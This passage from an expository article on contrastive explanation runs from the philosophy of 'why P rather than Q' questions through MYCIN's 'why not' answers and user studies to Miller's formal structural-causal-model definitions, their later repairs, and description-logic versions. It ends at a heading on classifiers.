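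In a later paper that Lavelle and colleagues discuss, Lewis was more permissive. He wrote that the absence of nerve gas in the air is keeping us alive, and that such claims are true but usually not worth mentioning. They reply that there are so many ways to die that "Why are we alive?" usually has no definite foil, so the absence of nerve gas does not answer it. It would be the right answer if other people were dying of nerve gas and we were not immune.

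Their solution depends more on ordinary expectations than they suggest. They criticise as too narrow the view that an absence is explanatory when it violates an expectation or responsibility. But deciding who normally waters Daisy's plants requires the same expectations. The advantage of putting these expectations into the foil is that a questioner can change them by asking a different question.

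The approach also lets one test whether an absence explains an outcome by supplying what was missing, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the foil results. For example, Daisy's housekeeper might admit that he did not water the plant but point out that it had botrytis, a disease that would have killed it anyway.

### Which facts and foils can go together?

Some contrasts make no sense, such as Gijsbers's example "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than wear a red sweater?" It is hard to see what would count as an answer unless something prevented Adam from doing both.

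Eric Barnes asked in a 1994 paper what makes a fact and a foil suitable for comparison. He warned against producing foils by swapping words in a sentence, the method most writers on the subject use. Ylikoski illustrates the warning with Finland's 2000 presidential election, which Tarja Halonen won. Swapping names produces foils in which Aho or Hautala won, but not one in which the election ended in a tie, although it is sensible to ask why Halonen won rather than tied.

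Barnes requires that the fact and the foil be possible outcomes of the same type of causal process. Voting can lead to a win for either candidate or to a tie, so any two of these outcomes can serve as fact and foil. Wearing a sweater cannot be the foil to eating a particular food, because a decision about what to eat does not lead to wearing a sweater.

Barnes requires the same type of process, not a single process. Sober once held that "Why P rather than Q?" presupposes a common cause of P and not-Q, but he now considers this a mistake, because Smith and Jones can have entirely separate medical histories. They still meet Barnes's requirement, since the same type of disease could have developed in either man. The requirement is somewhat vague because it doesn't specify how broadly to describe a process. Ylikoski also accepts a foil in which the Finnish result was annulled, although voters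 don't annul elections.

### Foils, surrogates and changes over time

Lipton calls the contrast between Smith and Jones compatible, because both men could have had paresis. Ylikoski denies that a fact and its foil can ever be compatible. He argues that the real foil is Smith's not having paresis, and that mentioning Jones is just a convenient way to refer to it.

Lipton makes a similar point, writing that we would really like to compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy. Nobody can observe such a world, so we look for someone similar in this one. A program is easier to study than Smith in this respect, because we can run it again on an altered input. Miller treats Jones's good health itself as the surrogate, and his formal account defines questions about foils separately from questions about surrogates.

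Ylikoski therefore takes the paresis question to be about Smith alone, whereas Gijsbers takes it to be about Jones as well. The difference matters when the outcome depends partly on chance. Ylikoski requires an explanation to specify a mechanism that ensures the fact occurs instead of the foil. Syphilis does not ensure that Smith gets paresis, so by this standard it is only a partial explanation. Gijsbers can instead answer the question about Jones, whose lack of syphilis ensures that he does not get paresis.

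The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber (2002) classify contrastive questions by what they compare:

- Within an object: why does this object have property P rather than property Q?
- Between objects: why does this object have property P while that one has property Q?
- Over time: why does this object have property P now, when it had property Q earlier?

Someone could ask why a barn burned to the ground rather than losing only its roof, why it burned while the neighbour's barn did not, or why it burned today when it was unharmed yesterday. Only the first question has a foil in the strict sense. The other two use surrogates, the neighbour's barn and yesterday's barn, which an investigator can compare with the burned barn to look for the difference.

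To explain why the barn did not lose only its roof, she has to work out how a smaller fire would have come about, and that imagined history may reasonably branch off from the real one at more than one point. Lavelle and colleagues show this with a longer version of the story about the milk. Clover always puts the milk back in the fridge, but that morning a phone call about a job interview distracted her. If the imagined history branches off when she leaves the kitchen, the milk spoiled because she did not put it away, but if it branches off earlier, the milk spoiled because the phone rang. Lavelle and colleagues accept both explanations but suggest that the one about the phone call may be better.

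## How did contrastive explanation enter AI research?

In the 1970s, computer scientists were already writing programs that answered "Why not Q?", at about the time Hansson and van Fraassen were working out the philosophy of "Why P rather than Q?" The best known was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built to advise doctors on bacterial infections. It used rules that medical experts had supplied. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is *Neisseria*.

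### Negative questions in MYCIN

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the work by members of the project, recounts that Edward Shortliffe added a command to display whichever rule the program was using. The command displayed the rule as code, and the group realised that doctors would find it useful too if it were in English. Members of the project later surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a program of this kind.

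By late 1976, a doctor could type questions about a MYCIN consultation and get answers. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues write that such a program should be able to explain, among other things, why it failed to make a certain decision. In one of their examples, a doctor asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. The program looks for every rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and finds one, rule 33. It then checks its record of the consultation to see why the rule didn't apply. Rule 33 requires a round organism, and MYCIN had already established that this one was rod-shaped.

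The question has a foil, streptococcus, but the answer explains only why MYCIN did not choose it and leaves out what favoured the leading candidate, *E. coli*. A doctor could find that out by asking how MYCIN had reached *E. coli*, since one of its rules for *E. coli*'s family requires a rod-shaped organism. The organism's shape therefore helps to explain why MYCIN chose *E. coli* rather than streptococcus. But MYCIN could not combine the two answers. Even to find out whether two organisms were the same, a doctor had to ask about each one separately and compare the replies.

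MYCIN could handle a question based on a mistaken assumption. If a doctor asked why it had not concluded that the organism was *E. coli* when in fact it had, the program explained how it had reached that conclusion. This is close to what van Fraassen recommends when a why-question has a false presupposition.

MYCIN was much worse at interpreting users' questions. The Stanford group later collected examples of its poor answers and found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what was known about the patient, and the earlier discussion. MYCIN kept no record of that discussion, so it could not use earlier questions to interpret the next one. An unstated foil is one source of such ambiguity.

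### Kean's model and the first user studies

Philosophical work on contrastive explanation had reached AI by 1998, when Kean published *A Characterization of Contrastive Explanations Computation*, a logical model that builds on Lipton's Difference Condition. Kean treats explanation as abduction, the search for assumptions that, together with what one already knows, would entail the observation. To explain why P rather than Q, one looks for something that helps to derive P and has no counterpart in a derivation of Q. *Why this and not that?* (2025) develops a related idea, also partly inspired by Lipton, in which an explanation must pair a formula that answers "Why P?" with a similarly structured one that answers "Why not Q?", so that a reader can compare them.

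Other researchers started from the questions users ask. In *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2009), Brian Lim and Anind Dey gave participants scenarios involving four context-aware applications, which act on what they detect about a user's situation, and asked what the participants would want to know. "Why not?" questions were common, and participants were more likely to ask them when an application had behaved inappropriately. Participants also asked, among many other things, what the application had done, what information it had used and what it would do in other circumstances.

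In the same year, Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami tested different explanations in an experiment with more than 200 participants. People who learned why a system had acted as it did understood it better, and trusted it more, than people who learned why it had not acted in some other way. So even users who often ask "Why not?" may learn more from an answer to "Why?" However, an explanation of why Q did not happen is, like MYCIN's answer about streptococcus, only part of a contrastive explanation, so the experiment does not show how well people would have done if they had been told the difference between P and Q.

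Steven Haynes, Mark Cohen and Frank Ritter also recorded the questions people asked while working with an intelligent system, and some were again "Why not?" questions. They turned the results into reusable designs for software agents that explain themselves in *Designs for explaining intelligent agents* (2009).

### Miller's review

In 2017, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg complained in *Explainable AI* that researchers were designing explanations for themselves. They took the idea from the software designer Alan Cooper, who had blamed bad software on programmers who design for people like themselves and compared this to inmates running an asylum. Miller and his colleagues argued that the people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge whether an explanation of it would help anyone else.

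To see how much the field knew about human explanation, they reviewed the 23 articles on the reading list of the workshop to which they were submitting the paper. They excluded a survey of psychological research and five articles that they judged were not about explainable AI. Of the remaining 17, eleven cited no experimental research on how people explain things, four cited some, one based an algorithm on it, and one they could not classify. Fourteen of the 17 presented something that could be evaluated, but only four of those evaluated it with data on human behaviour.

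Miller and colleagues call this a light survey and do not offer it as proof. A low score also did not mean that the research was bad. The LIME paper scored zero, although Ribeiro and colleagues had run several experiments with people to test which explanations were useful.

The paper refers readers to a much longer review that Miller wrote alone, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Authors date this review to 2017, 2018 or 2019. Miller posted the first preprint in June 2017 and a revised one in August 2018, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the review in 2019. He presented his formal model of contrastive explanation in a separate paper, which he posted in 2018 and published in a journal in 2021.

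For the review, Miller surveyed more than 250 works from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He draws four main conclusions from them:

- People ask why P happened instead of some foil Q.
- They expect one or two causes, and their biases affect which ones they choose.
- Citing probabilities is less effective than citing causes.
- Explaining is a social activity, so a good explanation depends on what the explainer thinks the other person believes.

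Miller regards the first conclusion as perhaps the most important, and he gives two practical reasons for building AI systems that explain by contrast. One is that a foil gives information about the person asking. People tend to want explanations of what surprises them, and the foil is often what they expected. A user who asks why a program chose "crow" rather than "magpie" has shown which part of the program's behaviour she does not understand.

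His other reason, which he takes from Lipton, is that giving a difference is often easier than listing all the causes. He illustrates it with a program that identifies arthropods from five features: the number of legs, eyes and wings, whether they have a stinger, and whether their eyes are compound. To explain why the program labelled an image "beetle" rather than "spider", one need only say that the animal has six legs and spiders have eight.

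The foil narrows the explanation in this example less than it seems to. In Miller's table, beetles and spiders differ in four of the five features, so the foil excludes only the stinger. It doesn't explain why one would mention the legs and not the wings, which is the subject of his second conclusion. The foil helps much more if the question is why the program chose "beetle" rather than "fly", because those two differ only in the number of eyes in the table. A foil therefore narrows an explanation more when it is more similar to the fact.

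Miller also criticises earlier AI research on contrastive questions. Michael Winikoff had written about how a software agent could answer "Why don't you believe ...?", and Maria Fox and colleagues had considered why a planning program did not do something else. Miller argues that most such work answers a contrastive question without giving a contrastive explanation, because it does not look for the difference between the two cases. The same is true of MYCIN's answer about streptococcus.

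### What the psychologists tested

Miller also claims that every explanation is contrastive, though these practical reasons do not require so strong a claim. He says that psychological research supports the claim, so it is more than a philosophical hypothesis.

Much of this research goes back to the psychologist Denis Hilton. In *Conversational Processes and Causal Explanation* (1990), a mainly theoretical article that Miller quotes at the start of his discussion of contrast, Hilton argues that explaining is part of a conversation, so an explainer has to work out what puzzles the other person and address that. In 1986, he and Ben Slugoski had proposed that people pick out as the cause whichever condition is abnormal compared with what usually happens. Their experiments supported the view that people's knowledge of what normally happens affects which information they use to choose a cause.

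Ann McGill (1989) tested the effect of the contrast more directly. Earlier research had found that students tend to explain their own choice of subject by describing the subject, and a friend's choice by describing the friend. McGill suspected that the students were answering a different question in each case. In her study, answers were more about the person when she asked why that person *in particular* had chosen the subject, and more about the subject when she asked why the person had chosen that subject *in particular*. Van Fraassen's question about Adam and the apple has the same ambiguity, and McGill's results suggest that people respond to it much as he would expect.

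In 1993 McGill and Jill Klein distinguished contrastive reasoning from counterfactual reasoning, both of which people use to judge what caused something. In contrastive reasoning, people compare the case with others in which the effect did not occur. In counterfactual reasoning, they imagine the same case without the suspected cause and ask whether the effect would still have occurred. Only contrastive reasoning involves the kind of contrast between outcomes that interests Miller.

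Miller describes an experiment in which Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues showed people two balls colliding and tracked their eyes. When asked what would have happened without the collision, participants looked along the path that the ball would have taken. This is good evidence that people imagine the absence of a cause when they judge causation. It does not show that they have a foil in mind when they ask for an explanation. The two are easy to confuse, and Miller insists on distinguishing them.

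A later experiment by Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon (2017) examined what people learn by explaining. Participants saw items from two categories, and some described the items while others explained why each one belonged to its category. The experimenters varied which features the two categories shared. Those who explained tended to learn the features that distinguished the categories. No one had told them to compare the categories, so the result suggests that people use a contrast when the context makes one available.

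Together these experiments make a good case that the contrast affects which explanation people give and what they learn from giving it. They do not show that every explanation is contrastive. The experimenters supplied a contrast, either in the wording of a question or by presenting two categories side by side, and observed the effect of changing it, so they could not test whether some why-questions have no foil.

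They also don't show how often people ask for contrasts. To measure that, researchers have to collect questions that people think of themselves, as Lim and Dey and Haynes and colleagues did. Those studies support the claim that people often ask contrastive questions, particularly when something has gone wrong, though people also asked many other kinds of questions. Miller's practical reasons apply whenever someone has a foil in mind, so it is enough for explainable AI that people often ask contrastive questions.

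### An early response

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, were among the first to take up the review. They argue that most research on explainable AI produces simple models that approximate complex ones, much as Newtonian physics approximates relativity. Such an approximation is useful to an expert who knows where it is inaccurate, but it can mislead anyone who does not. They considered contrastive explanations a promising alternative for people affected by AI decisions.

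Unlike many later authors, they told their readers that philosophers dispute the theory, and they cited Ruben's objections. They went ahead for practical reasons, because explaining one decision by contrast is simpler than explaining a whole model, whoever is right about explanation in general. This argument is sound, and it is safer than claiming that people only ever ask for contrastive explanations.

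Their account of the psychology is less careful. They write that the evidence in Miller's review shows that people prefer contrastive explanations, and cite two papers by Bob Rehder, but those papers are about how people use causal knowledge to categorise things and generalise from them, not which explanations people prefer. They also report that Miller and colleagues found no paper on the workshop's reading list that used social science, although several cited some and one based an algorithm on it.

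Mittelstadt and colleagues also treat contrastive explanations as counterfactual ones, which mattered more for later work. Their main example is a method they had published earlier. Computer scientists could use this version of the idea immediately because it turns explanation into a search for a nearby input. But it leaves out Lipton's comparison between two causal histories and does not cover questions about surrogates.

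Miller notes that if the aim is to make people trust a system, persuading them that a decision is right could sometimes matter more than telling them its true cause. Mittelstadt and colleagues see more danger in this than Miller does. Whoever chooses the explanation can choose one that discourages the recipient from challenging the decision, for example by citing a person's postcode when the postcode stands in for a legally protected characteristic.

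### What researchers left behind

Miller mentions the philosophical disputes in his review. He reports that Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea that every plain question has an implicit foil. They hold that someone who asks such a question, typically out of curiosity, wants an unbroken chain of causes leading up to the fact. Miller omits this objection from his list of main findings, where he states without qualification that people ask why P happened instead of Q, not just why P happened. He repeats the claim, again without the objection, in his later paper on structural causal models, which represent how some variables fix the values of others.

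Computer scientists adopted the term "contrastive" more readily than the research behind it. Borg and Bex observe in *Modeling Contrastiveness in Argumentation* that most contrastive approaches in explainable AI do not build on social scientists' findings about contrast in human reasoning. Yet Miller and colleagues had introduced contrastive explanation to the field as an example of what it could learn from the social sciences.

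The most serious omission in practice was identifying the foil the questioner has in mind. Miller had warned that people often ask only "Why P?" and that getting them to name a foil may be difficult or even infeasible. Using "not P" as the foil doesn't solve the problem, because it brings back the long list of causes that the contrast was supposed to shorten.

Miller suggested that a system might infer the foil from what would normally have happened, or from the user's gestures and gaze. According to Lipton, a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, so a system could also start with the alternatives that most resemble what occurred. These were suggestions for research, and Miller did not test them.

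Mittelstadt and colleagues agreed that choosing a relevant contrast is not straightforward, but their own method requires someone to choose a target output first. The target is obvious when a bank has refused a loan, but a program that labels pictures may have a thousand possible labels, and the method does not include a way to choose among them.

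## How can "why P rather than Q" be defined formally?

Lipton's Difference Condition does not specify what makes one event a cause of another, or what makes two events correspond. A program that looks for contrastive explanations needs definitions of both. Miller supplies them by extending a theory of causes and explanations that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2005.

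### Causes in a structural causal model

A structural causal model M consists of variables and equations. Factors outside the model determine the values of its exogenous variables. Every other variable is endogenous and has an equation that defines its value in terms of other variables. A context u assigns a value to each exogenous variable. If no variable depends on itself, directly or through other variables, the context and equations together determine the value of every endogenous variable. The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in model M and context u.

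One can also use the model to work out what would have happened if a variable X had had the value x, by deleting the equation for X, fixing X at x and recalculating the rest. The expression (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x]φ means that φ would then be true.

Miller's main example is the program from his review that identifies arthropods by five features.

| Label | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
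| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Any other combination of features gets the label "unknown". The animal's real type is an exogenous variable that determines the five features, which in turn determine the label. The model describes how the program works out the label from the features, not how genes make an animal a spider in nature. A structural causal model can therefore represent a classifier that has learned only correlations.

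Halpern and Pearl's idea of a cause is roughly that the outcome would not have happened without it. In the version that Halpern simplified in 2015, a set of facts X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ are both true in (M, u).
- AC2: there are other values x′ for X, and a set of variables Z (possibly empty) with actual values z, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, Z ← z]¬φ. In other words, φ would have been false if X had taken the other values while Z stayed as it was.
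- AC3: no smaller part of X = x meets AC1 and AC2.

The variables in Z deal with backup causes. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw at a bottle. Suzy throws harder, so she hits it first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy would have broken it. But Billy did not hit the bottle, and if we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw is a cause.

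Each of the five features is an actual cause of the label "bee", because changing any one of them while keeping the others gives "unknown". A cause can also have several parts. Miller extends the program so that it also checks people's labels for the pictures. The check fails only if the program and the person give different labels and neither label is "unknown". Suppose a picture shows a spider with seven legs and nobody has labelled it. The check would fail only if both the number of legs and the missing label were changed. These two facts together are an actual cause of the check passing, and each is what Miller calls a partial cause.

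### Two kinds of question and one kind of cause

Miller distinguishes two kinds of contrastive question. A counterfactual question has the form "why (M, u) ⊨ φ rather than ψ?" and concerns one situation, with ψ as the foil. A bi-factual question has the form "why (M, u) ⊨ φ but (M′, u′) ⊨ ψ?" and concerns two situations, with ψ as the surrogate. Miller's first preprint called them "alternative" and "congruent" questions. "Counterfactual" here refers to the foil, not to an altered input.

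He assumes that the fact and the foil in a counterfactual question cannot both be true. A question that seems to break this rule, such as "Why x = 4 rather than y = 5?", makes sense only if y has some other value, say 4. The full question is then "Why x = 4 and y = 4 rather than x = 4 and y = 5?", and those two outcomes exclude each other.

The answer to a counterfactual question is a pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, which gives the actual values of some variables and the values that the foil would have needed. It is a contrastive cause of ⟨φ, ψ⟩ in (M, u) if it meets five conditions:

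- CC1: X = x is a partial cause of φ.
- CC2: ψ is false in (M, u).
- CC3: by setting some variables to chosen values, one can reach a hypothetical situation in which X = y is a partial cause of ψ.
- CC4: every variable in X has a different value in x and in y.
- CC5: no larger set of variables meets the first four conditions.

Suppose someone asks why the program labelled a picture "bee" rather than "fly". All five of the bee's features meet CC1. In the hypothetical case where the label is "fly", all five of the fly's features meet CC3. But bees and flies have the same number of legs and eyes, and both have compound eyes, so CC4 removes those three features. Two contrastive causes remain, ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ and ⟨four wings, two wings⟩. If the foil is "beetle", the number of eyes differs too, which adds ⟨five eyes, two eyes⟩.

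CC3 also means that the foil has to be possible in the model. For example, if no change to the features would make the program output "scorpion", there is no contrastive cause for its output being "bee" rather than "scorpion". Miller thinks the right reply to someone who asks for one is that the foil could not have occurred.

### Do the differences work separately or together?

Miller lists the stinger and the wings as separate contrastive causes because each is an actual cause of "bee" on its own. Changing either one is enough to prevent the fact, "bee", but both must change to produce the foil, "fly". If only the wings change, the animal has a stinger, five eyes and two wings, which is not a combination in the table, so the label becomes "unknown". Miller introduces his definition by saying that a contrastive cause contains the minimum number of changes needed to make the foil true. This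 is true of the two pairs together but not of either one alone.

His first theorem is that if one makes the changes in all the contrastive causes at once, the foil becomes true and the fact becomes false. For example, changing both the stinger and the wings gives "fly".

Some foils can come about in several ways, and the changes collected from all of them may contradict each other. The theorem allows any selection of these changes that is consistent and as large as possible, but some such selections do not produce the foil. For the foil "spider or beetle", the changes include eight eyes, from the spider, and two eyes, from the beetle. One consistent selection gives the animal a spider's eight legs and a beetle's two eyes, and the program labels the result "unknown". The theorem is guaranteed to hold only if all the changes come from the same way of reaching the foil.

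In the refused loan example from the first section, either a deposit or a guarantor would have been enough. Miller's conditions give two contrastive causes, one for each missing item, in the same form as the stinger and the wings in the bee example. An applicant who thinks she needs both items will look for a guarantor she does not need. In the bee example, a user who thinks one difference is enough will wrongly expect that two wings would have made the bee a fly. A system that reports contrastive causes should indicate whether changing any one of them would be enough or all of them would have to change.

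Another of Miller's theorems fits the joint reading better. It states that the contrastive causes of φ rather than ψ are the ordinary actual causes of φ in a restricted model, where exactly one of φ and ψ is always true. This formalizes the idea that "rather than Q" allows the person answering to assume "P or Q". If the program's only possible inputs are bees and flies, the wings cannot change unless the stinger changes too. On the most natural reading, the cause in the restricted model is then the stinger and the wings together, which is hard to reconcile with listing them separately.

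Miller also argues, following Lipton, that someone who knows only the number of wings can explain why the label is "bee" rather than "fly", although she cannot give all the causes of "bee". She can tell the two apart because, among bees and flies, only bees have four wings. But she cannot conclude that changing the number of wings alone would have changed the label to "fly".

### Lipton's history or Lewis's?

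Miller presents CC4 as Lipton's Difference Condition, which compares two actual histories. When there is only one situation, those histories are the same, so there is no second case to compare. Miller takes the second case from CC3, which concerns what would have caused the foil in a hypothetical situation. In this respect he follows Lewis, whose rule also uses a hypothetical history, but Miller's answer is a pair of values, while Lewis's is a single event.

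Lipton used Lewis's visit to Melbourne to argue against Lewis's rule, and the example is also a good test of Miller's definition. Suppose that Lewis goes to Melbourne if Monash invites him, and otherwise goes to Oxford if Oxford invites him, and that both invite him. For Lipton, the Monash invitation does not explain why Lewis went to Melbourne rather than Oxford. Under Miller's definition, it does. Without that invitation Lewis would have gone to Oxford, so ⟨Monash invites him, Monash does not⟩ meets all five conditions. This result agrees with Lewis's rule and is reasonable in this model.

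The hypothetical situation also helps with Lipton's unsolved problem about the invitation that Cambridge did not send. In Miller's definition, two events correspond if they are different values of the same variable, and the second value must be a partial cause of the foil. An invitation from Cambridge would not have helped to send Lewis to Oxford, so its absence fails CC3. The drawback is that whoever builds the model chooses the variables and so determines which events can correspond.

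Bi-factual questions are closer to what Lipton had in mind, because both histories are real. If the program labelled one picture "bee" and another "fly", one takes the partial causes of each label in its own situation and keeps the variables whose values differ. The answer is again the stinger and the wings. Miller knew of no earlier work in AI that answered such questions, though he cites a study by Danding Wang and colleagues (2019) in which some intensive care clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar complaints but possibly different diagnoses.

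The two situations can also involve different models, for example before and after an update. The answer then includes any equations that changed. The outcomes can be the same. In one of Miller's examples, the first model sets a variable to the larger of two inputs, and the second sets it to the first input. If the first input is 1 and the second is 0, both models give 1. Someone who expected the update to change the result can learn that the equation changed but the change makes no difference for these inputs.

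### What the questioner already knows

A cause becomes an explanation, in Halpern and Pearl's theory, only for someone who did not already know about it. They represent a person's knowledge by K, the set of contexts that she considers possible. In Miller's version, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩ is a contrastive explanation for her if it meets four conditions:

- CE1: in every context in K, the fact is true and the foil is false.
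- CE2: in every context in K where X = x is true, the pair is a contrastive cause, though it may contain more than it needs.
- CE3: no smaller part of the pair meets CE2.
- CE4: X = x is true in some contexts in K and false in others, so she learns something from it. A similar condition applies to X = y in a hypothetical situation.

Suppose the program labels a picture of a seven-legged spider "unknown". A user who knows only that the animal has eight eyes and no stinger asks why the label is not "spider". The explanation is the pair ⟨seven legs, eight legs⟩. Without a foil, the explanation would be only that the animal has seven legs, and she would have to work out how many a spider should have.

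Oddly, these conditions leave the question about the bee and the fly without an explanation. K contains only contexts in which the label is "bee", and only one combination of features produces that label. Anyone who knows the table can therefore deduce the stinger and the four wings from the label alone and has nothing left to learn, so no pair meets CE4. Miller accepts a similar result for a program that plans actions, arguing that a person who can work out the answer does not need an explanation.

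Most people who use a classifier do not know how it turns features into labels. Miller's more general definition is harder to read than the simple one, but it fits these users. In this definition, K contains possible models as well as possible contexts, and an explanation includes a statement about how the model works. A user who knew everything about the seven-legged spider except how the label check worked might ask why the picture passed rather than failed. The useful part of the explanation is the rule that a picture passes whenever either label is "unknown". Likewise, an explanation of "bee rather than fly" for someone who has never seen the table must include what the program requires of a bee and of a fly.

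### A fault in the underlying definition

Miller based these conditions on Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition of explanation. Halpern later changed that definition, and McAreavey and Liu show that the old definition's faults carry over to Miller's conditions.

In one of their examples, lightning is enough to start a forest fire. A dropped match can also start it, but only if someone has spilled benzine. The questioner knows that there was a fire and that lightning struck. She doesn't know whether anyone dropped a match or spilled benzine, only that if someone dropped a match, someone had also spilled benzine.

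Under the 2005 definition, lightning alone does not explain the fire, although it is the obvious explanation. This is partly because she already knows about the lightning and partly because a match and benzine might have started the fire anyway. "Lightning and no match" does count as an explanation, because it is new to her and rules out a fire started by a match and benzine. "Lightning and a match", "lightning and benzine" and "lightning and no benzine" also count.

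The contrastive version is worse because it works with parts of explanations, so the lightning can be left out. For the question of why there was a fire rather than no fire, it gives four answers, including ⟨match, no match⟩ and ⟨no match, match⟩. The second means that there was a fire because nobody dropped a match, and that somebody would have had to drop one for there to be no fire. McAreavey and Liu call this "seemingly nonsensical".

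They fix this by replacing the underlying definition. In Halpern's revised definition, an explanation must be sufficient, meaning that making it true would bring about the outcome in every context the questioner considers possible, but it need only include part of an actual cause. The contrastive explanations of the fire are then ⟨match, no match⟩, ⟨lightning, no lightning⟩ and ⟨fire, no fire⟩, which no longer include the answer about the missing match. The last explanation merely repeats the question, but a further condition of Halpern's excludes anything the questioner already knows, and only ⟨match, no match⟩ meets it.

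Borner, who proposed a third definition, objects that a match on its own could not have started the fire. Under Halpern's definition, the match is an explanation only because this questioner can deduce the benzine from it. Borner thinks people are not perfect reasoners, and that leaving out whatever they could deduce amounts to setting them riddles. Under Borner's definition, the match and the benzine together are a potential explanation, one that the questioner considers possible but does not know to be true. McAreavey and Liu's contrastive version of this definition also avoids the nonsensical answer. But it lists ⟨match, no match⟩ and ⟨benzine, no benzine⟩ as two separate explanations, so it loses some of what Borner gained by joining them.

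McAreavey and Liu then give a general recipe that works with any definition of explanation. It pairs part of an explanation of the fact with part of an explanation of the foil in some hypothetical situation. The two parts must concern the same variables, differ in the value they give each variable, and be as large as possible. McAreavey and Liu prove that Miller's definition and both repaired versions follow this recipe, provided that the fact and the foil are never both true. Miller relied on this condition in his own proof without stating it.

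In this recipe, the contrast selects from explanations that another theory has already supplied, so it cannot make a bad theory of explanation into a good one. For example, the choice between Halpern's theory and Borner's depends on how much one can expect people to deduce, and adding a foil does not settle that.

### Contrast without causes

Some AI systems deduce their conclusions from a database of facts and rules. Description logics are formal languages for writing such databases, and medical terminologies such as SNOMED CT use them. An explanation in such a system cites the statements that a conclusion follows from, instead of its causes.

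Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) define contrastive explanations for these systems in *Can You Tell the Difference?* In their example, a university interviews anyone who is qualified and has published in a journal. Someone is qualified if they lead a research group or have funding, and postdocs cannot lead groups. Alice leads a group, has funding and has published in a journal. Bob is a postdoc who has published only at a conference. The system concludes that Alice gets an interview but does not conclude that Bob does.

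Existing methods explain the two results separately. The explanations might be that Alice has a journal article and leads a group, and that Bob would have got an interview if his conference paper had been a journal article and he had had funding. Both are correct, but they are hard to compare because they involve different ways of qualifying for an interview. A better answer is that both have published, but only Alice's publication is in a journal and only she has funding.

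To get such answers, Koopmann and colleagues look for a pattern with blanks in it: x published in y, y is a journal, and x has funding from z. The pattern has to meet these requirements:

- With Alice's details in the blanks, every statement is true, and together with the rules they entail that she gets an interview. None of them is superfluous.
- With Bob's details, the statements would also entail an interview.
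- Some of the statements are already true of Bob. These are the commonality, and the rest are the difference.

If the missing statements contradict something in the database, the explanation also lists the conflicting facts. Without the rule about funding, for example, Bob would have to lead a group. He cannot do so because he is a postdoc, so the explanation would include that fact.

Koopmann and colleagues call Bob the foil. But the system actually failed to conclude that he gets an interview, so in Miller's terms the question is bi-factual. The answer still requires a hypothetical case, because it lists what would have to be added for Bob to get an interview.

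As with the forest fire, some answers that meet the definition only repeat the question, such as that Alice gets an interview and Bob does not. Allowing only statements written explicitly in the database excludes these answers, but it can also exclude better ones. Suppose that professors are qualified, and that a job goes to anyone who is qualified and nominated. Alice is a nominated professor, and the database lists Bob as qualified. If only explicit statements count, the difference is that Alice is a professor and a nominee and Bob is neither. If deduced statements count too, both are qualified and the only difference is the nomination. The second answer is better, since Bob did not need to be a professor. To find such answers, Koopmann and colleagues suggest preferring explanations in which the two cases have as much in common as possible.

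*Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds a second kind of question. Besides asking why Alice but not Bob belongs to a class, one can ask why Bob belongs to one class rather than another, for example why the system classifies him as a theorist rather than an AI expert. "Why bee rather than fly?" is also a question of this second kind.

They also show that a literal translation of Lipton's rule does not work well in these logics. It would combine the reasons for the fact with whatever is missing for the foil. In their example, a company hires people who are qualified and are AI experts, and publishing in an AI field makes someone an AI expert. Alice publishes in machine learning and Bob in mathematics. Bob could be hired if mathematics counted as an AI field. The literal translation would list this missing statement but omit that Bob publishes in mathematics, which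 readers need to know to see why the statement would help him.

Their own definition therefore has three parts: what supports only the fact, what is already true and would support only the foil, and what the foil still lacks. It also removes statements that match when the names are swapped, such as "Alice is qualified" and "Bob is qualified". (The printed formula keeps a statement if either it or its renamed version is absent from the other side, but the worked example is correct only if both must be absent.) The preferred answer is that Alice publishes in machine learning and Bob does not. An answer in which Bob becomes an expert by working in the field, while Alice became one by publishing in it, ranks lower because the two routes differ.

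One of their theorems supports Lipton's view that a contrast can make a question easier. They construct a chain of n rules with two routes through each step, so the number of smallest explanations of why Alice belongs to the final class doubles with every step. There is only one smallest explanation of why Alice belongs to it and Bob does not, which is that she is in the first class and he is not. The rules apply equally to both, so the explanation leaves them out, however long the chain is.

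Other contrasts are hard to compute. Koopmann and colleagues prove that a program can quickly find an explanation whose difference contains no unnecessary statements, if it can already check what follows from the database. Avoiding conflicts with known facts is much harder, and the explanation can grow exponentially with the size of the database because it may have to introduce new individuals. In tests on realistic databases, their prototype answered about 70% of questions within ten minutes. The differences it found contained fewer than two statements on average, mainly because many databases had a simple structure.

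Mahmood and colleagues have a faster method for comparing two individuals. It takes the reasons that apply to Alice, replaces her name with Bob's, and checks which resulting statements are missing. On 41 databases this took about 0.4 seconds on average, and the missing statements conflicted with known facts in 4 per cent of cases. Comparing two classes, which their prototype does not do, is harder because there are no names to swap. Even in a simple description logic, deciding whether an explanation below a given size exists is NP-complete, which usually means the time needed can grow very fast with the size of the database.

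## How are contrastive explanations computed for classifiers?

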